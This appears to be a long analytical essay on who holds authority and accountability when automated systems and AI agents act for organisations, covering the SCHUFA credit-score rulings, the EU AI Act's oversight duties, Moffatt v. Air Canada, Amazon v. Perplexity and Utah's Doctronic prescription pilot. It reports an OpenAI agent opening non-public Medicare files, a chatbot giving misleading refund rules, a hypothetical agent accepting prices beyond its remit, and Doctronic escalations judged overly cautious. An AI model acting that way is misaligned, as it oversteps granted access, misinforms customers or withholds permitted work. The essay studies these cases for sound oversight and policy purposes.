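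Lee and colleagues call the employee in this position an "explainer-of-record", the person who answers to the customer for the bank's automated decision. The accountability-authority asymmetry, in which workers still answer for outcomes that the system now decides, was most visible among the bank staff. They had no equivalent of the button that the invoice clerk could have used to stop the duplicate payment.

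However, the banker is less accountable than the clerk in another respect. Bovens's definition covers actors who explain their own conduct and may face consequences for it. The banker explains a decision she did not make, to a customer who can complain but probably can't do much else to her. Under Bovens's definition, the bank is the accountable party and she is its spokesperson. Lee and colleagues use a wider definition, which includes her because it covers anyone who has to justify, explain or absorb the consequences of a decision.

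A bank may also have good reasons not to let her override a refusal. If the loan officer could have reversed the second friend's refusal, he might have done so because he knew the first friend, while an equally deserving stranger would still have been refused. Staff who know exactly which answers lead to approval could also coach customers to give them. These are reasons not to let her decide alone, but they are not reasons to stop her from sending the facts about a bankruptcy to somebody who can reconsider the case.

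The interviews show how this arrangement works but not how common it is, and the five with bank staff could also have missed many needs. If one bank employee in five had a particular need, a random group of five would include nobody with it about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). This group was not random, because Lee and colleagues recruited through university mailing lists and flyers in workplaces. They report that the last interviews in each field added no new kinds of need, but this is only mildly reassuring with five or six people per field.

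Each role corresponds mainly to one field, so some of what the staff wanted may come from banking rather than the arbiter role. The study didn't include customers or the people who chose the systems. Some of these banks may have had a credit department that could reverse a refusal, even if the branch had no easy way to reach it.

### A refused loan and the SCHUFA judgment

In July 2018 a German woman applied for a €5,000 loan from TeamBank's EasyCredit service. The bank asked SCHUFA, a private credit agency, for her score and received one of 85.96 per cent. To predict a person's behaviour, SCHUFA groups her with people who have comparable characteristics and assumes that she will behave as they did. The bank took the score to mean "significantly increased to high risk" and refused the loan, although SCHUFA had no record of any missed payment, according to PPC Land's *German court says Schufa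 must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*.

She asked SCHUFA for an explanation. It told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers, the lenders, made the actual decisions. *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, a commentary on the German digital-policy site Netzpolitik, describes the general pattern as organised irresponsibility, in which the bank points to SCHUFA and SCHUFA points back to the bank.

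Her complaint reached the Court of Justice of the European Union. It concerned Article 22(1) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This rule seems to cover neither a credit score nor a refusal based on it, because the fully automated scoring looks like mere preparation and a person may have been involved in the decision to refuse.

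The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) went through the three conditions in turn:

1. **There must be a decision.** The GDPR doesn't define the word, but its preamble extends it to "a measure" that evaluates someone. The court held that this was broad enough to include calculating a score.
2. **It must rest solely on automated processing.** Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, a form of automated processing.
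3. **It must significantly affect the person.** The German court that referred the case had found that a bank refuses a consumer loan in almost all cases where the score is too low.

Producing a score is therefore an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The CJEU ruled this way partly because, if only the bank's action counted as a decision, the applicant couldn't demand the reasoning from SCHUFA, and the bank generally wouldn't have it to give. The American bank staff had much the same problem.

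Under the judgment, whoever determines the outcome in practice makes the decision, regardless of who signs the refusal. In the terms used earlier, TeamBank had the formal authority, but if it nearly always followed the score, SCHUFA had the real authority. The court applied the "solely automated" condition to the scoring, not to the bank's procedure, so having an employee sign whatever the score implies doesn't seem to take the scoring outside Article 22.

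Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the duties under Article 22 now fall on the agency as well as the lender. Such scoring is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law or based on her explicit consent. Even then, she must be able to give her own view, contest the decision and have a human intervene. The CJEU left the German court to decide whether existing German law authorised the scoring.

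One odd result is that SCHUFA's legal position depends on what a bank later does with its score. If SCHUFA sends the same score to two banks and only one relies on it heavily, SCHUFA has made an automated decision only for that bank.

### Proving that the score decided

The court didn't define "strongly", and it accepted the premise in the German court's question that the bank relied heavily on the score. German courts then disagreed about what an applicant had to prove, as PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* describes. A court in Bayreuth presumed that the score had been decisive unless shown otherwise, and awarded €3,000 in damages. A court in Leipzig held that a risk of the score being decisive was enough. Appeal courts required specific proof, and OLG München (2025), the appeal court in Munich, held that Article 22 doesn't protect people from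 merely having a score produced.

It is hard to prove how much a credit score affected a bank's loan decisions. Suppose a bank refuses 96 of every 100 applicants with low scores. These applicants may also have low incomes and large debts, which could explain the refusals. A better test is to compare them with applicants who have the same incomes and debts but better scores. If the bank refuses 30 in 100 of those, the score made most of the difference, but if it refuses 94, the score hardly mattered. Only the bank is likely to have these figures.

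Two later rulings made the applicant's task easier. In November 2025 the administrative court in Wiesbaden decided the original case. TeamBank had argued that the score was one of many factors, along with income and existing debts. But it requested a score for every application, from a model built for EasyCredit, and the court considered this reliance strong enough, as PPC Land reports.

On 21 October 2026 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, ruled on four other claims against SCHUFA. Applicants still have to show that a score substantially determined a decision against them. But Berliner Zeitung's *Schufa-Urteil* (2026) explains that the court will presume this if SCHUFA sent a company a score and the company rejected the applicant at around the same time. SCHUFA can rebut the presumption, according to *Neues Schufa-Urteil stärkt Schuldner* (2026).

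Closeness in time is weak evidence that the score caused the refusal. At a bank that requests a score for every application, every refusal comes soon after a score, including those where the applicant had no income. The presumption makes more sense as a way to assign the burden of proof. SCHUFA has a contract with the bank and can ask how it used the score, whereas the applicant can only guess.

The ruling was a partial win for SCHUFA because it gives people no right to a detailed explanation unless they have suffered a disadvantage. The court sent the four cases back for a finding on whether there had been one. The Netzpolitik commentary objects that people can see the details of the calculation only after they have lost the loan or the flat. The criticism is fair, since an applicant would want to find an error before applying.

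New German legislation should largely remove this condition. Noerr's *Act implementing the Consumer Credit Directive 2023 passed* (2026) records that parliament added a provision on scoring, section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act, in April 2026. Reuters' *Schufa erzielt am BGH Teilerfolg über Auskunftspflicht* (2026) reports that the provision takes effect on 20 November 2026 and that SCHUFA will have to explain its methods whether or not the person has lost a contract. PayTechLaw, writing about the draft, considered it unclear whether the provision would satisfy EU law.

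### What SCHUFA has to explain

The Wiesbaden court ruled that SCHUFA must tell the applicant which of her data it used and why they help to predict repayment. SCHUFA must also rank the data by their influence on her score, and explain how different data would have changed it and why a score of 85.96 per cent counted as high risk. It doesn't have to publish its formula. The court left the data protection authority to choose how to enforce the ruling, and allowed appeals.

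The American bank staff wanted something close to this. In a design exercise after the interviews, they sketched explanations for customers, including some that showed which changes would lead to a different result.

On 17 March 2026, SCHUFA introduced a new score to replace its old model. It runs from 0 to 999 points and uses 12 criteria instead of about 250 (Mondaq, *The 2026 SCHUFA Score Reforms And Implications For Financial Services Firms*, 2026). People can recalculate it themselves. The old basic score will remain in use alongside it until the end of 2028 at the latest (Deutschlandfunk, *Kreditauskunft*, 2026). But an applicant who can reproduce her score still doesn't know what score the bank required or what else it considered, so she may not understand why it refused her.

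### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The GDPR gives rights to the loan applicant. The EU's AI Act also regulates the people who oversee the AI system. The Act classes AI systems that assess a person's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud.

Article 14 requires the provider to design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what software proposes. Article 26(2) requires the deployer, here the bank, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Amendments in 2026 postponed both duties for credit systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December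 2027.

The branch managers in the interviews could not have served as overseers under these rules, because they could see that a disaster had caused a bankruptcy but had no authority to act on it. But the Act doesn't require the overseer to be the person who meets the customer. A bank could comply with Article 26(2) by assigning oversight to three well-trained people in its credit department, without giving branch staff any more authority.

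Those three people would also need enough time to look at the cases, because an overseer who sees 500 refusals a day has very little real authority over those decisions, even with the right to reverse any of them.

Article 86 also gives people significantly affected by a decision the right to have the deployer explain what part the high-risk system played and what the main elements of the decision were. This puts a duty on the bank, whereas the SCHUFA judgment put one on the credit agency. Neither duty is owed to the employee who has to talk to the customer. The Act does not cover software that only applies rules written entirely by people, so some underwriting software will fall outside it.

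### Reasons for refusal in the United States

American law requires lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, whether a person or a machine made the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must generally notify the applicant of a refusal within 30 days of receiving a completed application. The notice must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can request them. "You failed to achieve a qualifying score" is not a sufficient reason under Regulation B.

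An applicant therefore doesn't have to prove, as she did in Germany, that a score was decisive before she can learn anything. But the official commentary on Regulation B lets a lender give a reason as short as "length of residence", without explaining how or why it counted against her. The Wiesbaden court requires a much fuller explanation.

A second statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, applies when the lender used a credit report. The lender's notice must give the applicant the score it used and the main factors behind that score. It must also state that the credit agency did not make the decision and can't give the specific reasons for it. This is almost the opposite of the SCHUFA judgment, because American law treats the lender as the decision-maker even if it followed the score in every case. The applicant has one clear party to ask, but that party may not have had the real authority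 over the decision.

These duties also applied to the American banks, yet their staff had very little to tell customers. One likely explanation is that the bank owes its reasons to the applicant and can send them by letter, without giving the employee anything to say to the customer. A phrase like "length of residence" also wouldn't have helped the loan officer explain why one friend got a loan and the other didn't.

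### When the employee cannot change the result

An explanation can help a refused applicant even if the employee who gives it has no power over the loan. If the refusal was based on a debt that belongs to someone with the same name, the applicant can have the record corrected. If it was based on a high credit card balance, she can pay some of it off or try a lender with different criteria. If the reasons suggest discrimination, she can show them to a lawyer.

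An explanation helps much less in cases like the bankruptcies. The customer already knows that she went bankrupt, and the record is accurate. She objects that the system gives the bankruptcy too much weight in her circumstances. An explanation won't change that weight, so she needs a person who can.

In the German case, only staff at SCHUFA can correct the score, and only staff at the bank can grant the loan. The applicant has to get SCHUFA to act and then take the result to the bank.

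| Question | The American bank branches | The EasyCredit loan |
|---|---|---|
| **Who may act?** | The bank; branch staff had little power to change a refusal | TeamBank |
| **Who acts?** | The underwriting system | SCHUFA's scoring system, then TeamBank |
| **Who must check?** | Unclear from the staff's accounts | Where Article 22 applies, a person at SCHUFA if the applicant asks |
| **Who answers for the result?** | The bank in law, the employee in conversation | SCHUFA for the score, TeamBank for the refusal |
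| **What record remains?** | The notice of refusal and any reasons given | The score, its recipient and its date, and the bank's refusal |

Neither column has a place for what the customer told the employee. A bank could add one without letting branch staff grant loans. The branch manager would attach a note saying, for example, that a flood caused the bankruptcy. A named credit officer would then have to reply within a few days with a new decision or a reason for keeping the old one. The employee would still be explaining someone else's decision, but she could tell the customer who made it and whether that person knew about the flood.

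## Agents dealing with people and systems outside the organisation

When a bank uses software to decide on loans, an employee may explain a refusal to the customer. Many agents, however, deal with outsiders directly. They answer customers' questions, write to suppliers and log in to other companies' websites. The outsider usually can't see what the organisation has permitted the agent to do.

Suppose the invoice firm's agent can email suppliers about missing order numbers. One supplier replies that its prices will rise by 6 per cent in March, and the agent answers, "Thank you, we accept." The finance manager never allowed it to agree prices. Whether the firm owes the higher price depends on the distinction between actual and apparent authority, which existed in law long before software.

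### Actual and apparent authority

Lawyers also use "agent" for a person who acts for a principal. That person is called a "representative" here to avoid confusion with software. A representative has actual authority if she reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants her to do the act. She has apparent authority if an outsider reasonably believes that she may act for the principal, and the principal's own conduct gave rise to that belief. These are roughly the definitions in the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law. Either kind is enough to bind the principal.

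If a human clerk had accepted the price rise, she would have lacked actual authority. But if the firm had let her settle prices with this supplier for years, it would probably have to pay, and it couldn't avoid paying by producing an internal memo the supplier had never seen. This is sensible because the firm could easily have told its suppliers that only the manager agrees prices.

These rules fit software badly. According to *Delegating to Machines*, a set of slides on the law of AI agents, the Restatement requires a representative to be a person with legal capacity, and AI systems have no legal personality and can't be sued. Actual authority also depends on what the representative reasonably believed. A court can read the software's instructions and permissions, but the two may conflict. For example, the invoice agent's email account let it write anything to anyone, while its instructions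 covered only order numbers.

Apparent authority is harder to judge when the agent is software. People know roughly what a shop assistant may promise, because shop assistants are familiar. They have no such expectations of a chat window, and the same software might give out opening hours at one company and approve refunds at another. If a human representative exceeds her authority, the outsider may also be able to claim against her personally. Software has no money, so an outsider who can't hold the principal to the deal has nobody else to claim against.

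Courts can avoid much of this by treating the software as a tool. They then have to decide whose tool it was.

### Air Canada's chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and that day Moffatt visited Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. A chatbot on the site told Moffatt that people who had already travelled could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its answer linked to a page with the opposite rule, that the airline accepted no claims after travel. Moffatt bought a ticket to Toronto and later one back to Vancouver, and applied for the reduced fare on 17 November. The following February, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still didn't refund the difference.

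In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim heard by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission", because in effect it made the chatbot a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that the airline was responsible for all the information there. The argument would have been odd even without a chatbot, since companies are routinely held responsible for what their telephone staff tell customers.

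Rivers didn't ask whether the chatbot had actual or apparent authority to change the refund policy. He treated the claim as one of negligent misrepresentation, which required Moffatt to show that

- Air Canada owed them a duty of care, which followed from the commercial relationship;
- the chatbot's statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading;
- Air Canada had made it negligently;
- Moffatt had reasonably relied on it;
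- the reliance had caused a loss.

Air Canada's best argument was probably that it was unreasonable to rely on the wrong information when the correct rule was one click away. Rivers rejected it because customers had no reason to know that one part of the website was accurate and another wasn't, and Air Canada didn't explain why they should have to check one against the other.

The choice of legal rule could affect whether the next company is liable. Under apparent authority, a company would have to honour its chatbot's offer however carefully it had built the chatbot, whereas under negligence it might avoid liability if it had tested the chatbot thoroughly and the chatbot still made a mistake. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, which may have been a fixed script and not an agent. It also relied on terms in its tariff without giving the tribunal a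 copy.

Rivers ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees. The damages were the difference between what Moffatt had paid and what two bereavement fares of $380, plus taxes and charges, would have cost. (They should have been $670.88. The decision totals the tickets Moffatt bought at $10 too little, and puts the cheaper outbound fare at $10 too much.)

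Nobody at Air Canada had authorised refunds after travel, yet the airline had to pay for one. The decision is a weak precedent because the tribunal's rulings don't bind the courts and Air Canada defended itself poorly. A better defence probably wouldn't change the basic point that a company is responsible for its own website, since it's hard to see who else could be.

### Amazon and the shopping agent

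Air Canada's chatbot acted for the website's owner, whereas the assistant in Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity, acts for the visitor. If a user asks for a phone charger, the assistant can log in to her Amazon account and order one. According to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed in the Amazon store, and repeated this when the assistant appeared there. Perplexity had also chosen not to use a user-agent string that would identify to websites when the assistant was active. Amazon wanted one so that it could block the assistant.

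Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. Under the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity had intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation and obtained information from it, and that this had caused losses of at least $5,000 within a year.

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary ban while the case continued. She found strong evidence that Perplexity entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", as quoted in Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*. There was a precedent in Facebook v. Power Ventures (2016), where the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that a platform may revoke a third party's access even if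 its users consent, as Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains. According to McCarthy (2026), in *When Can Amazon Block an Agentic AI Service?*, people who knew the CFAA more or less expected her ruling.

The ban was due to take effect on 17 March, but Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit put it on hold for the appeal. At the hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung said that "much of this case turns on the proper analogy", according to a news report reposted by Stockopedia. He suggested one in which the user gives Perplexity her key and Perplexity then enters Amazon's computers. The alternative is that the user opens the door herself, using Perplexity as a tool.

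On 4 August the judges chose the tool and lifted the injunction. Their reasoning went roughly as follows.

1. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, and this means a person or a company. However advanced the assistant is, it is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", in the passage quoted by McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*.
2. To access a computer is to enter it, a definition the judges took from a 2021 Supreme Court decision.
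3. Comet runs on the user's own machine. Perplexity may receive screenshots from it and send the assistant instructions, but this alone doesn't amount to entering Amazon's servers. The user enters them, with the assistant's help.
4. If the statute is ambiguous, courts must read it against liability, because it is a criminal law. Amazon's reading could have made ordinary shoppers criminally liable for helping Perplexity to get in.

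They reached the same result under the Californian law, although it defines access more broadly. They distinguished Power Ventures as a case mainly about authorisation, with little analysis of access.

The Ninth Circuit never decided whether a user's permission is enough when the site's owner objects, because Perplexity probably hadn't accessed anything and so its authorisation didn't matter. The law firm ZwillGen lists the question of user permission among those left open, along with Perplexity's possible liability under other laws. The judges disclaimed any "new legal regime governing agentic AI".

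Their reasoning makes the user responsible for entering the store, though she controls only part of how it happens. She asked for the charger, but Perplexity decided that the assistant wouldn't identify itself, and the assistant relies on instructions from Perplexity's servers as well as from her. This looks like an authority-accountability mismatch. It could become a practical problem, because the judges noted in a footnote that Amazon may still regulate its users' access through its terms of service, and a shopper who breaks those terms might lose her account. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting beneath McCarthy's post, asks what other claims Amazon might bring against users. He also thinks the ruling invites scrutiny of exactly what a provider does for its users, because at some point that nobody has yet defined, the provider itself becomes the one that acts.

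Amazon asked for a rehearing by a larger panel on 18 August, according to FindLaw. The court refused on 10 September, leaving the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint, claiming that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted something the company had told the Ninth Circuit (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). At a hearing on 20 November, the judge in California indicated that at least one claim, about the conduct of Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*, 2026).

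The latest ruling became public on 1 December. A federal judge in California dismissed part of the amended case but let Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads go ahead, as Eslinger (2026) reports in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*. The ruling doesn't decide whether Amazon will win those claims.

The August ruling depended on the assistant working through a browser on the user's own computer. If Perplexity's servers do more of the processing when the user shops on a phone, it becomes easier to argue that Perplexity itself is accessing the store. Responsibility for the same purchase may therefore depend on where the software runs, which most shoppers have no way of knowing.

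| Question | Air Canada's chatbot | Perplexity's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| **Who may act?** | The chatbot could inform customers, but nobody had authorised refunds after travel | The user permits the purchase and Amazon forbids the assistant |
| **Who acts?** | The chatbot | The assistant, though under the August ruling the user enters the store |
| **Who must check?** | Air Canada, which had to take reasonable care over accuracy | Unsettled |
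| **Who answers for the result?** | Air Canada | The user for entering the store, and possibly Perplexity under other laws |
| **What record remains?** | The customer's screenshot and the emails | Server records, with no string to mark the assistant's visits |

A signed delegation credential would improve the record in the second column by showing Amazon who had sent the assistant, but it wouldn't oblige Amazon to give the assistant access.

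### Files on a Medicare portal

In June 2026, a month before the attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The incident later came before a parliamentary hearing.

Neither actual nor apparent authority helps much here. OpenAI could not give an agent the right to open files that OpenAI itself had no right to open. Apparent authority protects outsiders who relied on what a representative seemed entitled to do, and whoever ran the portal had not relied on the agent.

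The reasoning in the Perplexity case is more useful, though only as an analogy, because Australian law is separate. If a tool can't enter a computer, some person or company must have done so, and with Comet it was the shopper. If no customer was directing the OpenAI agent, the obvious candidate is OpenAI. But the CFAA covers only intentional access, and it's quite possible that nobody at the company intended the agent to open those files. Treating an agent as a tool works much better when someone directs it to a system than when it accesses one that nobody chose. At the June hearing, Judge John Hinderaker, one of the Ninth Circuit panel, asked whether an AI agent ever has intent.

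Parliament can ask for an explanation without proving intent. A hearing is a forum in Bovens's sense, and members can ask why the agent was able to reach the files as well as who, if anyone, intended it to reach them.

### Moving the interface without the accountability

In *Moffatt*, a chatbot took over a task that a web page or a telephone clerk could have done, and the airline remained responsible. *Redrawing the AI Map* (Hydari and Muzaffar, 2026) proposes a theory of when responsibility will stay with the same party in this way. It distinguishes the interface boundary, where people start a task and software routes the work, from the accountability boundary, where responsibility, evidence, review and sign-off lie, along with the means of defending the result later.

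A general-purpose agent could take a request and call on other companies' software to fulfil it. An accountant might ask such an agent to check a client's ledgers, and never open the specialised audit program that does the checking. The program's maker has then given up its interface, which people in the industry call "going headless". Agents make arrangements like this much cheaper because they find the right tools, decide what order to use them in and monitor the results. Economists would normally expect firms to buy more work from outside as the cost of doing so falls.

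Hydari and Muzaffar argue that two things limit this. The first is verification cost, the cost of finding out whether an output is correct, complete, defensible and fit to use. The second is responsibility transferability, which is how far the duty to stand behind an output can move to another organisation, for example through a warranty, insurance or certification.

A lawyer is responsible for the brief she files even if she can check every citation in it, so easy checking alone doesn't allow responsibility to shift. Contracts can also prevent that shift, as when the terms for coding agents make the user responsible for the output.

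The theory predicts three strategies.

| Task | Cost of checking | Can responsibility move? | Predicted strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting data from standard documents | Low | Yes | **Component:** any agent can call the service |
| Signing off an audit | High | No | **Integrated:** evidence, review and sign-off stay with whoever must defend the result |
| Legal drafting that ends in a filed document | Low for citation checks and first drafts, high for the final commitment | Only for the early steps | **Dual-track:** the early steps become components and the final commitment stays integrated |

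Document extraction is easy to check. If an agent reads an invoice total as $4,130, somebody can compare it with the invoice in seconds, and the provider can promise a certain accuracy in the contract. An audit opinion is harder to check because it depends on the quality of the evidence, on which errors are large enough to matter and on professional responsibility, and it is worthless without supporting documents. An outside agent may still request the audit or run some of the calculations. The strategy counts as integrated as long as the accountable firm controls the evidence, the review and the signature.

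Either obstacle alone is enough to predict integration. A company can sometimes overcome a high verification cost if a certifier or insurer takes on the risk, so a task may become a component as such services develop. The company may also integrate the task again after a failure shows that checking was harder than assumed.

The treatment of first drafts is less convincing. A lawyer can quickly see whether a draft cites real cases, but to notice that it omits the best argument, she would have to work out that argument herself, which is the laborious part of drafting.

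### Rule debt

A business rule can also pass from people to an agent without anyone deciding that it should. At the invoice firm, written policy lets a price exceed the order by 2 per cent. A colleague adds a line to the agent's instructions that allows 10 per cent for one courier, because of a temporary fuel surcharge. The surcharge ends and the colleague leaves, but the line stays in the instructions. The agent can still pay that courier $3,300 on a $3,000 order without asking anyone. The limit under written policy is $3,060, and the finance manager is still accountable for payments above it.

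Hydari and Muzaffar use the term "rule debt" for the burden that builds up when decision rules move out of an organisation's formal systems and into prompts and agent workflows that nobody governs. The term is modelled on technical debt, the future rework that programmers create when they take shortcuts. Such a rule has no owner, version history or test record, and nobody monitors its effects for changes or compares it with official policy. Somebody eventually has to find these rules and do the missing work. Forty such rules also form 780 pairs that might contradict each other.

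A prompt can contain a business rule without creating rule debt. If the colleague's line had carried her name and an expiry date, and the firm had tested it like any other change, it would have been an ordinary business rule written in English. The debt comes mostly from how easy prompts are to edit. Changing a payment system usually takes a request and a programmer, and those steps had provided some of the control over changes.

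### How the theory fares against the three cases

Hydari and Muzaffar illustrate their seven propositions with document processing, legal services, audit, clinical decision support and procurement, but they do not test them against data on what firms actually do. A fair test would rate the verification cost and transferability of many tasks before looking at how firms had arranged them. Otherwise, researchers could too easily conclude that responsibility was hard to transfer just because a firm kept the task in house. The dual-track strategy also makes the theory harder to test, because almost any mixed result will fit if the task can be divided finely enough.

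*Moffatt* is the best example here of responsibility that would not transfer, because Air Canada tried to leave it with its chatbot and failed. The case also resembles rule debt. The airline's web page gave one refund rule and its chatbot gave the opposite, and a grieving customer found the conflict before the company did. But the chatbot's answer may have come from a fixed script inside an official system. If so, the problem was a contradiction between two formal systems, not a rule that had moved into a prompt.

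Hydari and Muzaffar's theory only partly fits the dispute between Amazon and Perplexity. The interface moved from Amazon's store to Comet's assistant, and Amazon had commercial reasons to object. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* reports that Perplexity described the lawsuit as an attempt to keep out agents that "don't have eyeballs" for advertising. This matches what Hydari and Muzaffar expect about the power of whoever controls the user's screen. But in their theory a company chooses whether to make its service available to agents, and here the interface moved although Amazon had refused. They also assume that people know who is accountable and ask whether the duty can move, but the courts are still deciding who was accountable to begin with.

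The Medicare incident lies mostly outside the theory, which concerns work that organisations arrange to have done. Whoever ran the portal had not offered the files as a component or agreed on who would be accountable for their use. To prepare for such visits, an organisation has to rely on access controls, because it has no contract with the visitor and may not learn of the visit until afterwards.

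## Laws that fix when authority changes hands

In the Perplexity case, judges had to work out afterwards who had accessed Amazon's store. A law can instead settle in advance when software may decide and when a person must take over. Utah has done this for repeat prescriptions and Britain for self-driving cars.

In Utah, an AI system made by Doctronic can renew prescriptions under a pilot the state agreed to in October 2025. State and federal laws don't technically allow this, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but Utah waived its own requirements and the Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene. The waiver is temporary and rests on a 2024 statute that lets the state suspend particular rules while a company tests an AI product.

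### How Doctronic renews a prescription

The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which all the parties signed despite its title. A renewal works roughly like this:

1. The patient proves her identity and photographs the label of her current medicine.
2. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a service that holds pharmacy dispensing records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, a physician takes over.
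3. The AI asks about her condition, side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent tests.
4. It either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or escalates the case to a physician licensed in Utah.
5. The pharmacy receives the renewal with a label showing that it came from an AI system. The pharmacist can refer it to a physician.

The AI also has to escalate if the case is too complex, information conflicts, or the patient may have a complication from the medicine. The patient can ask for a human review at any point. The AI is not allowed to start a new medicine or change a dose.

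The agreement lists 192 permitted drugs. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) describes the exclusions as controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The last exclusion does not cover every drug that calls for laboratory tests, because the memorandum also proposes requiring results for four permitted drugs: the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, the anti-clotting drug clopidogrel and the diuretic chlorthalidone.

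### The 250-patient threshold

| Phase | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every decision, before the renewal reaches a pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone later | 5–10 per cent of renewals each month |

*AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, a Becker's Hospital Review article relaying a Politico report, gives the first threshold as 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine, but the agreement sets it at 250 patients in total. The agreement lists nine classes of drugs, so a threshold for each class would require 2,250 reviewed prescriptions.

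The agreement also lists measures, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no passing thresholds. Read on its own, it would let the 251st patient enter phase two even if the first 250 cases had gone badly. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) says that phase one must first demonstrate "consistent safety". This condition is more sensible than a patient count alone, but it leaves officials to decide what "consistent" means.

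Accounts of phase two also conflict. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* says the company will check a 10 per cent sample in that phase, but the agreement requires physicians to review every decision.

The pilot was still in phase one about seven months after its public launch in January 2026. The agreement runs for 12 months from its last signature, so it would expire on 24 October 2026 unless the state granted the one extension allowed, of up to a year. Utah has meanwhile approved a second renewal service, from August AI. Like the first, it begins with review before the medicine reaches the patient and then moves to review afterwards (Holland & Knight, *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots*, 2026). *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) covers the launch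 of the new pilots.

### What the reviewing physicians found

In May, Utah published results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal for 72 per cent of requests and escalated the other 28 per cent. The reviewing physicians agreed with 91 per cent of the recommendations and wanted more information about the rest. They considered 31 per cent of the escalations overly cautious.

Doctronic also reports a higher figure, saying that either the first or a second physician found 97 per cent of recommended renewals appropriate. The second physician reviewed only the cases the first had questioned, so this procedure could raise the level of agreement but not lower it.

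The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, who judged each case on the information the AI had collected. A physician may correctly approve what is on her screen and still miss a symptom the AI never asked about. The state has started an independent review, according to Fierce Healthcare.

About three months into the Doctronic pilot, nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the state, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Disagreements between the AI and physicians carried at most a "minor-to-moderate" risk under a published rating scheme. An outside team that deliberately attacked the system found possible vulnerabilities, though the state thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The state had no robust evidence of benefit yet because it had left most of those measurements for later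 phases.

### What 250 clean cases would prove

Suppose that physicians review 250 renewals and find no serious errors. If the true rate of serious errors is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)²⁵⁰. The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/250) ≈ 3/250 = 1.2 per cent

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Across 100,000 renewals, an error rate of 1.2 per cent would mean 1,200 serious errors. The real number could be far lower, even zero, but 250 cases are too few to establish that.

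The calculation assumes that the cases are independent, that every case has the same chance of a serious error, that the reviewers catch every such error, and that later cases resemble the first 250. All of these are doubtful here:

- The threshold counts patients, and Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle says that many return almost immediately for a second or third prescription. Several renewals for one person aren't independent evidence.
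- If reviewers catch only half of the serious errors, the upper bound doubles to 2.4 per cent, or 2,400 errors in 100,000 renewals.
- The other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, says the company can "tune the system" to approve more medicines after overly cautious decisions. Any clean record from before such a change belongs partly to a different system.

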